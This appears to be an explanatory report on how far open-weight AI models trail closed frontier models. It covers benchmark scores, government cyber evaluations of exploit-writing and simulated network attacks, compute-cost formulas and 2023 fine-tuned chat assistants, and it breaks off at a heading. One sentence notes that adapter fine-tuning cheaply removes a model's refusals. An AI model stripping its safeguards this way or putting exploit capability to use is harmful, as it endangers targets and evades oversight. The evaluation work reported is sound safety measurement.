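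The scores below are percentages. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| FrontierScience | public | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
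| SWE-bench Verified (software) | public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software) | private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (cybersecurity) | public | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 looks almost level with the frontier on tests of school mathematics and science, but far behind on PortBench, where a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language and pass hidden tests. Every model scores above 90 per cent on the mathematics and science tests, so they could hardly show a gap if there were one. Training towards public questions could also explain the difference, but the two cybersecurity tests are public and still show large gaps.

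The fairest comparison is between the two software tests, with an allowance for scores bunching together near 100. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the share of points a model wins divided by the share it loses. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public SWE-bench Verified and 5 times on the private PortBench, which fits the suspicion of training towards public tests very well. But Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so its lead is no larger on the private one. The results support some training towards public tests but don't show how much, because there is only one private software test and GLM-5.2's score has a margin of error of four or five points.

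Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 more favorably, placing it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own software test, whose questions could not have leaked. Public results from the testing company vals.ai were closer to Z.ai's account. Tom's Hardware reports that when vals.ai ran every model with the same tools on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 came within a point of Opus 4.7 and about four points of Opus 4.8. Terminal-Bench also consists of practical tasks with many steps, so a general weakness at such tasks can't explain why GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Opus 4.8 on PortBench.

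Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is much more optimistic about Chinese models, saying that they have almost completely closed the gap with the best American ones. The report mainly covers progress in 2025 and warns that benchmarks are becoming less reliable. The mathematics and science scores in CAISI's table could support the claim that the gap has nearly closed, but the scores for harder software work do not.

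### Cyber tasks and simulated attacks

Government institutes have tested open-weight models most thoroughly in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a technically minded beginner to problems for a specialist with over ten years' experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

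Open models fell further behind on longer attacks. AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and the 32-step attack on it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier in this field even when it was new.

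AISI combines these results into a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network simulations less weight because it has fewer of them. The simulations also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds in them may not succeed against a well-protected company.

The narrowing may not last. Both of AISI's comparisons use closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The four-month lag measured in June is the time open-weight developers took to match those older models, and it does not show how long they will need to match what closed developers released in April.

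The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest closed models. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models achieved it in 20 on average.

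In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest closed models. The assessment covered only cyber ability and did not estimate the lag in months. Neither institute appears to have published an assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro by early December 2026.

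Other groups have found similar lags using different tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. It also found that the length of the hacking tasks models can handle has been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as the best open models could. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an index of cyber tests on which GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the performance of closed models from six or seven months earlier.

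Epoch's figure is longer than the four months that AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. The jump in April may have lengthened the lag again, but the tests differ too much to be sure. A model half a year behind the frontier can still have dangerous skills. In a separate report that month, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

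### Why the estimates disagree

Training towards public tests explains part of the difference. The 17-benchmark study and GLM-5.2's low PortBench score both support this explanation. So does the blogger thezvi, who guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind overall and thought its benchmark results were probably better than its practical performance. But such training does not explain all of the difference, because Kimi K3 ranks high on the private AA-Briefcase, and the gaps are large on public tests such as HLE-Diamond and ExploitBench, where such training should have narrowed them.

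A narrower range of training data would explain the public gaps better. The 17-benchmark study suggests that large closed developers have more varied data and learn more from business customers, while open-weight developers concentrate on tasks that resemble benchmarks. If so, open-weight models should do worst on unfamiliar work, whether or not the questions are secret. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a skill that few developers are likely to have trained for. The 17-benchmark study infers that the lag in everyday work is probably longer than on private tests, but calls this speculation.

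Open models may also be weaker on long tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both did relatively worse in AISI's 32-step attack than on its short tasks. AISI says its results cannot distinguish a model that doesn't know how to take the next step from one that loses track of a long plan. The weakness probably does not extend to all long tasks, since Kimi K3 nearly came first on AA-Briefcase, which allows up to 500 turns per task. Kimi averaged almost an hour per task, so it may have compensated for lower efficiency by working longer.

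None of the three explanations easily accounts for the lag of only 4.4 months that Mozilla derived from METR's task lengths, since METR's tasks are mostly private and many are long. METR's own result for Kimi K2 in November 2025 was much less favourable to open models. METR measured a task length of 58 minutes, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. METR has rated few open-weight models, so Mozilla's fitted curve is weak evidence against the longer lags found elsewhere.

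The best single estimate of the lag on difficult, unfamiliar work in 2026 is probably about six months. CAISI's overall comparison and most of the cyber results are close to that. The study's estimate of 8 to 10 months may well be right for some kinds of reasoning, but its method and most of its known errors push the figure up. Four months remains reasonable for the broad mix of tests in Epoch's general index.

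### Closed models that outsiders cannot use

All these lags are measured from a closed model's release, so they leave out any time the developer held back the finished model. This omission shortens the measured lag on both public and private tests, so it can't explain why the two kinds of test give different lags.

Restricted releases also make it unclear which model counts as the frontier. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its index but marked it as not currently available for use. Including such a model widens the score gap, even when the tests and date are the same.

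CAISI's comparison included Mythos Preview, a restricted model, and its effect on the measured gap varied by benchmark. On ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits, GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind Mythos Preview but 19 behind GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the comparison. On PortBench, which tests rewriting software, the gaps were 38 and 36 points. On CTF Archive Diamond, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview. In mid-2026, a ranking limited to generally available models would therefore have missed nearly half of the gap in writing exploits but almost none of the gap in rewriting software.

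## What it costs to train and run a matching model

Open-weight developers have far less computing power than the closed leaders, which alone could explain a lag of several months. More training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, generally produces a better model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

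### The final training runs

An open-weight model's training compute is approximately six operations for each parameter in use, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). Closed developers rarely publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders rely on indirect clues. Epoch AI therefore attaches a confidence label to each of its estimates.

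| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | (calculated above) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely |
| Grok 4 | closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | **speculative** |
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | **speculative** |
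| gpt-oss-120b | open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | confident |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely |

GPT-4 took about six times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, which came out 21 months later. GPT-5 took about eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5, if the speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right. That estimate may well be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

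More training compute doesn't guarantee a better model. By these estimates, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used almost eight times as much as GPT-5 but scored lower on the ECI, 147.4 against 150.

### What the $5.6 million bought

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Many people took this as the price of a frontier model. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, drew wide attention in early 2025. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day on fears that AI would need fewer chips, according to Bloomberg's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors*.

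DeepSeek itself had said that the sum covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The run was cheap mostly because it used relatively little compute, and its price per operation was not unusual. At DeepSeek's rate, the 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would cost about $56 million. Anthropic put the real cost at "a few tens of millions of dollars", according to a note published by Willison (2025).

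The other costs are much larger:

- **Experiments.** Epoch AI finds that they take most of the computing budget at AI companies. Followers can't avoid them either, since MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final runs.
- **Staff.** Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, and those at DeepSeek $100,000 to $200,000.
- **Disappointing runs.** OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a very large model that many people found underwhelming. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI thought it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.
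- **Chips that can't do anything else.** You also estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 would have tied up about half of OpenAI's processors for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The $5.6 million is better understood as what one more training run costs a company that already has the chips, the staff and a working training recipe.

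### A formula for the lag

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. A developer that finds a way to reach the same ability with half the operations doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows *G*-fold every year, and open-weight developers always have 1/*R* as much as the frontier. They reach today's frontier level once their own effective compute has grown *R*-fold. If that takes *L* years, then *G* to the power *L* equals *R*, so

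$$L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

Some round numbers show how it behaves:

| Compute disadvantage, *R* | Yearly growth, *G* | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | about 9 months |
| 3 | 20 | about 4.4 months |
| 10 | 6 | about 15 months |

Because of the logarithms, large differences in compute produce only modest differences in time. With *G* at 20, halving the disadvantage *R* shortens the lag by 2.8 months, whether from 20 to 10 or from 4 to 2.

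The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has made a similar calculation for the United States and China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports IFP's estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Those two numbers imply a *G* of about 13. IFP thinks distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) cuts that lead by about half.

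The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the disadvantage, *R*, from a measured lag. With *G* at 20, a four-month lag corresponds to an *R* of 2.7 and a six-month lag to an *R* of 4.5, both well below the tenfold difference in spending. Either open-weight developers get more out of their compute than closed developers do, most likely through distillation, or public tests overstate how capable open-weight models are. The lag of 8 to 10 months found on private benchmarks corresponds to an *R* between 7 and 12, which is consistent with that difference in spending.

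### Where the growth comes from

*G* combines two things: developers use more compute each year, and they learn to use it better. Ho and colleagues separated them with a simple equation for a model's ability, *C*, given its training compute, *F*:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparisons within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in ability should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Given that value, *b* can be calculated for every other model, and it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

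The yearly gain is very uncertain. It is fourfold when estimated from the Llama 2 family alone and twentyfold from the Llama 3.1 family alone, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

The same numbers give a value for *G*. Frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so effective compute grew by a factor of exp(0.55/0.168), or about 26, a year. 20 is therefore a reasonable round number. A *G* of 6, as in the last row of the table, would mean that the frontier's training compute stopped growing and only the methods improved.

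On these estimates, better methods account for 0.3 of the 0.55 units of progress, slightly more than half. Kaplan goes further, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Part of the evidence comes from comparing capability scores with pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902 and scored 127 and 149, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

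The improvement in these cases must have come mostly after pretraining, chiefly from reinforcement learning. It doesn't measure the effect of better methods alone, because reinforcement learning also uses compute. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers need a great deal of compute to find out which methods work.

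Open-weight models allow a rough check on the sixfold figure. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's R1-0528 (May 2025) and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5 (January 2026). R1-0528 scored 142.2 on the ECI and K2.5 scored 148.2. Using Ho and colleagues' value for *k*, the extra compute accounts for about 1.5 points of that six-point gap. If better methods and data account for the rest, efficiency rose about 5.5-fold a year. The close match with the sixfold figure is partly luck, since each score could be several points off. Moonshot AI claims a smaller gain for Kimi K3. Its technical report puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of K2, released a year earlier, according to *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026). That number probably leaves out some of the gains from post-training.

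### Cheaper for everyone

If a forecast sets a fixed target, such as matching GPT-4, any developer's efficiency gains make it cheaper to reach each year. GPT-4's final training run took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $36 million at DeepSeek's price per operation. If the compute needed for the same ability falls sixfold a year, the cost after three years is about $165,000. If it falls only threefold a year, the cost is $1.3 million, which hundreds of organisations could pay.

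The compute needed to reach some fixed levels of ability may fall even faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the least compute any model had needed to reach each level. For models from 2023 to 2025, that requirement fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that the result is due to a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. The next model at the same level was therefore bound to look much more efficient.

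The objection is a good one if the question is how fast methods improve. But the higher range may still be relevant to forecasting when a downloadable model will match a named model, provided the named model was itself inefficient.

Shared efficiency gains don't help in the same way when the target is moving. If a new method makes everyone's training six times as efficient, a closed developer with ten times the compute still has ten times the effective compute. In Ho and colleagues' equation, the difference in ability is *k* ln *R*, which doesn't depend on how fast the field is moving. For an *R* of 10, the difference is 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points in early 2026.

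The lag in months depends on how fast the frontier is rising. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the frontier began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Ho and colleagues estimate that the rate went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. At those rates, a constant tenfold disadvantage would have meant a lag of about 13 months before the change and about 7 months after it, with the same score gap. A shrinking lag is therefore weak evidence that open-weight developers are catching up, because the lag also shrinks when the frontier speeds up and the score gap stays the same.

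### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that everyone gets new methods at once, but Epoch AI points out that even a developer who understood a closed model's methods on the day of its release would need about three months for a new training run. Working out the methods takes longer. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

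Delays of this kind lengthen the lag less than one might expect, because only the methods arrive late. If efficiency grows *a*-fold a year and methods spread after *d* years, the lag becomes

$$L = \frac{\ln R + d \ln a}{\ln G}$$

With *R* at 10, *G* at 20 and *a* at 6, a three-month delay raises the lag from 9.2 to 11 months. A one-year delay would raise it to over 16 months.

Some gains may not spread at all. METR investigated how much Anthropic's own AI systems speed up its research. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. Rivals can't copy such an advantage from a published paper. If a closed developer's efficiency rose twelvefold in a year and everyone else's sixfold, *R* would double,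 for example from 10 to 20, even if nobody bought more chips.

The benefit of a method can also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each token, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a very large one. A developer with a tenth of the compute would then gain less from the same method, so it would have less than a tenth of the effective compute. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this and assumed it doesn't happen.

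*R* may not stay constant either. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has changed little so far, but expects it could widen over the next few years. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold a year. If an open-weight developer's budget grew only twofold a year, *R* would double annually, and each doubling would add almost three months to the lag.

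Money and compute don't reliably produce a capable model, so a rich company that decides to release its weights won't automatically close the gap. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (second quarter of 2026) counted five companies that had been able to spend the billions a cutting-edge model now takes, and judged that three of them were getting poor results. One of the three was Meta, once the main hope for open-weight AI.

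### Running the model

The price of running a model with a given level of ability is falling about as fast as the price of training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year because of market forces, better hardware and better algorithms. But much of the progress on hard benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run, so the newest abilities can still get more expensive to use.

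Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models small enough to run on a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of the analysis kept by Longterm Wiki. The models had up to 40 billion parameters, and the card, an Nvidia RTX 5090, cost under $2,500. The researchers cautioned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI had listed no newer estimate by the end of October 2026, but small models have kept improving. In November, Willison wrote about running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, on a laptop.

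The strongest open-weight models have instead grown larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, divided among 896 "experts". It uses only 16 experts for each token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, less than 4 per cent of the total. This design saves much of the calculation in training and use, but it doesn't save memory, because any expert might be needed for the next token.

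Moonshot AI compressed most of the parameters to four bits, or half a byte, each, which gives the 1.4 terabytes reported by Bloomberg and Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The compressed format also stores a scaling factor for every block of 32 parameters, bringing the total to about 1.5 terabytes. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 47 of them just to hold the model.

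The cost of a machine that can run Kimi K3 depends on how the owner wants to use it. *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?* (Raymond, 2026) estimates that a usable speed requires at least 12 to 16 Nvidia H200 processors, in a system costing 100 to 200 million yen (very roughly $1 million). *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) prices the 64 processors that Moonshot recommends, presumably for serving many users at once, at over 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million), and notes that they draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can deliver.

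Most people who use Kimi K3 will therefore rent access to it. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of a comparable closed model. The 64 processors cost as much as some 160 billion output tokens, so buying the hardware makes sense only for hosting companies, very heavy users, and organisations that can't let their data leave their premises. Hobbyists have already compressed the model further, with some loss of quality. Even at two bits per parameter, it would take up about 700 gigabytes, the memory of 22 gaming cards.

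## Turning a base model into a chat assistant by fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads a base model can turn it into a chat assistant for a tiny fraction of what the base model cost to train. In spring 2023 several groups did so on very small budgets. Their assistants sounded like ChatGPT but knew less and made more mistakes. Many people concluded from these projects that open models would soon be as good as ChatGPT. Open models closed the gap in knowledge and accuracy only after developers released much stronger base models, and by then post-training had become expensive too.

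### Training on example replies

Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first step, keeps the base model's training objective, which is to predict the next token. Only the text is different. The developer collects example dialogues and adds markers that show where each message begins. For a prompt *x* and an example reply *y*, the training program minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

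Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token of the reply, given the prompt and the reply so far. A token with a probability of 10 per cent adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with 90 per cent adds 0.1. The sum usually leaves out the user's messages, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

This method never shows the model a bad reply. Preference data, such as Olmo 3's pairs of better and worse answers, fill the gap. The Olmo team trained on its pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

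$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the better reply, $y_l$ is the worse one, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI formula. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more probable relative to the worse one, compared with the frozen copy. A larger β keeps the model closer to that copy.

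### Adapters

Fine-tuning every weight takes far more memory than running the model. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement for the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, at over 780 gigabytes. That is 12 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient (used to calculate how to change the weight) and eight for running averages kept by the usual training algorithm.

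Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer would multiply its input *X* by a weight matrix *W*, it now computes

$$Y = XW + s\,X L_1 L_2$$

*W* has *h* rows and *o* columns, $L_1$ has *h* rows and *r* columns, and $L_2$ has *r* rows and *o* columns. The number *r* is small, and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains 67 million weights. With *r* set to 8, the two small matrices together contain 131,072, or 0.2 per cent as many, and only these need gradients and running averages. But the adapter can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions.

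Dettmers and colleagues also compressed the frozen weights to four bits each. Every weight becomes one of 16 levels, multiplied by a scaling factor shared across its block of weights. The levels are closest together near zero, where most weights lie. The program converts the weights back to 16 bits for each calculation but updates only the adapters. The compression brought the 65-billion-parameter model under 48 gigabytes, small enough for one professional GPU.

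Compressing the weights barely affected quality. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, LLaMA models fine-tuned with adapters on compressed weights averaged 53.1 per cent, compared with 53.0 for adapters on uncompressed weights. The researchers compared the method with full fine-tuning only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) describes the method as standard among people who work with Llama models. The method also makes it cheap to remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning.

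### Four assistants from the spring of 2023

Meta's LLaMA was the first strong base model that hobbyists and academics could get. Its licence allowed only research use, but the weights leaked online in early March 2023. Three of the four best-known assistants of that spring were built on it.

| Assistant | Base model | Source of the example replies | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | won 90 comparisons with text-davinci-003 and lost 89 |
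| Vicuna | LLaMA 13B | ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online | 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as judge |
| OpenAssistant | Pythia 12B | volunteers | preferred to GPT-3.5-turbo in 48.3% of comparisons |
| Guanaco | LLaMA 65B | volunteers (the OpenAssistant data) | 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, with GPT-4 as judge |

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) began with 175 instructions and answers written by people. Text-davinci-003, a model from the same GPT-3.5 series as ChatGPT, produced 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. The five student authors judged the comparison between Alpaca and text-davinci-003 themselves. They reported that Alpaca made up facts more often than the OpenAI model, for instance naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's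 Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the low price and the source of the data as a threat to companies like OpenAI.

OpenAssistant used conversations written by volunteers instead of copying a rival's model. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations and ranked alternative replies. The data set grew to 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Stanley (2023), a contributor, announced the first models on 15 April after four months' work on the project.

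Heise's *OpenAssistant* attributes part of the 48.3 per cent figure, which suggests near-parity with ChatGPT, to OpenAssistant refusing less often. It also reports that the figure falls to about 40 per cent without some unusually favourable examples. A user who prefers any answer to a refusal is judging OpenAI's policy more than its model's ability. ChatGPT was far ahead on tests of skill. In a table by Kilcher and colleagues, a Pythia-based version of OpenAssistant solved 10 per cent of the programming exercises in HumanEval, and ChatGPT solved 72 per cent. Another version, built on the base model Falcon 40B, outranked ChatGPT on Vicuna's chat prompts but solved only 9 per cent of the exercises.

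Guanaco's result has similar problems. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 9,000 of the OpenAssistant examples, using one GPU for 24 hours. They evaluated it by Vicuna's method, in which GPT-4 marks replies to 80 prompts out of ten. Guanaco's 99.3 per cent of ChatGPT's score has a margin of error of 4.4 points. It is also the average of two results, 101.9 per cent when GPT-4 read Guanaco's reply first and 96.7 per cent when it read ChatGPT's first.

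Fine-tuning had not made the model more knowledgeable, since LLaMA 65B scored 63.4 per cent on MMLU beforehand and 62.2 per cent afterwards. In a separate contest, human raters placed the smallest Guanaco, with 7 billion parameters, well above ChatGPT, although it scored 36.6 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would give 25. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that the chatbot benchmarks of the time could not be trusted to measure how good a chatbot was.

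### The leaked Google memo

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo arguing that the company was losing its lead to open-source developers, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023), of SemiAnalysis, published the leaked text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy.

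Sernau's argument rested on adapters, which cost about $100 each and took less than a day to train, so almost anyone with an idea could try it. Adapters also stack, so one person can add instruction following and others can add dialogue, reasoning or tool use. The sum of many low-rank changes can have a higher rank, so a small model could in principle improve a great deal without anyone retraining it. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch discards those improvements. Sernau therefore expected small models that improved every few days to overtake large ones, and judged that the best were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT".

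SemiAnalysis published the memo but noted that it disagreed. In *Leaked Google document*, Willison (2023) called the memo the most interesting piece of writing about language models in a while.

Stacking is mathematically sound, but the forecast also requires each round of fine-tuning to add ability. Sernau's evidence for this came largely from preference tests. Besides OpenAssistant's 48.3 per cent, the memo cited Koala, an assistant from the University of California, Berkeley. Users liked Koala's answers at least as much as ChatGPT's more than half the time. Sernau doubted some of this evidence and described Vicuna's evaluation method as "suspect".

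### What imitation copied

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, who had built Koala, soon published the best-known rebuttal, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies, varying the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the replies came from conversations that users had shared online.

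About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' replies to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the best imitation model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general problem-solving, training on these broad conversations did not raise scores above the base model's, and some scores fell.

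The researchers also made a narrower data set by having ChatGPT write 6,000 trivia questions with short answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17 | 20 |
| broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| trivia questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

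Imitating ChatGPT on one kind of task therefore worked much better than imitating it in general. The scoring may exaggerate both effects because an answer has to match the reference exactly. This would penalize a model that has learned to chat for its extra words and favor one trained on short trivia answers. But the scoring can't explain the lack of progress on MMLU, where the model only has to choose an option.

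The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13 per cent of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81 per cent, and a second reply from ChatGPT itself 83 per cent. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. In one example, the imitation model compared two machine-learning algorithms in a neat list that was completely wrong.

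Such an answer looks good, and a crowd worker who isn't an expert would need a long time to check it. The researchers had also removed programming questions from the comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, which hid one of the areas where ChatGPT was far ahead. GPT-4's ratings largely matched those of the human raters, so replacing people with a model did not solve the problem.

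More imitation data did little to improve the models, but a larger base model helped on every test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models. They had tested only supervised fine-tuning of fairly small models, and they acknowledged that reinforcement learning or better-chosen data might work better. Later developments supported their prediction that one group can easily copy another's style and behaviour if their base models are equally good.

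### A thousand careful examples

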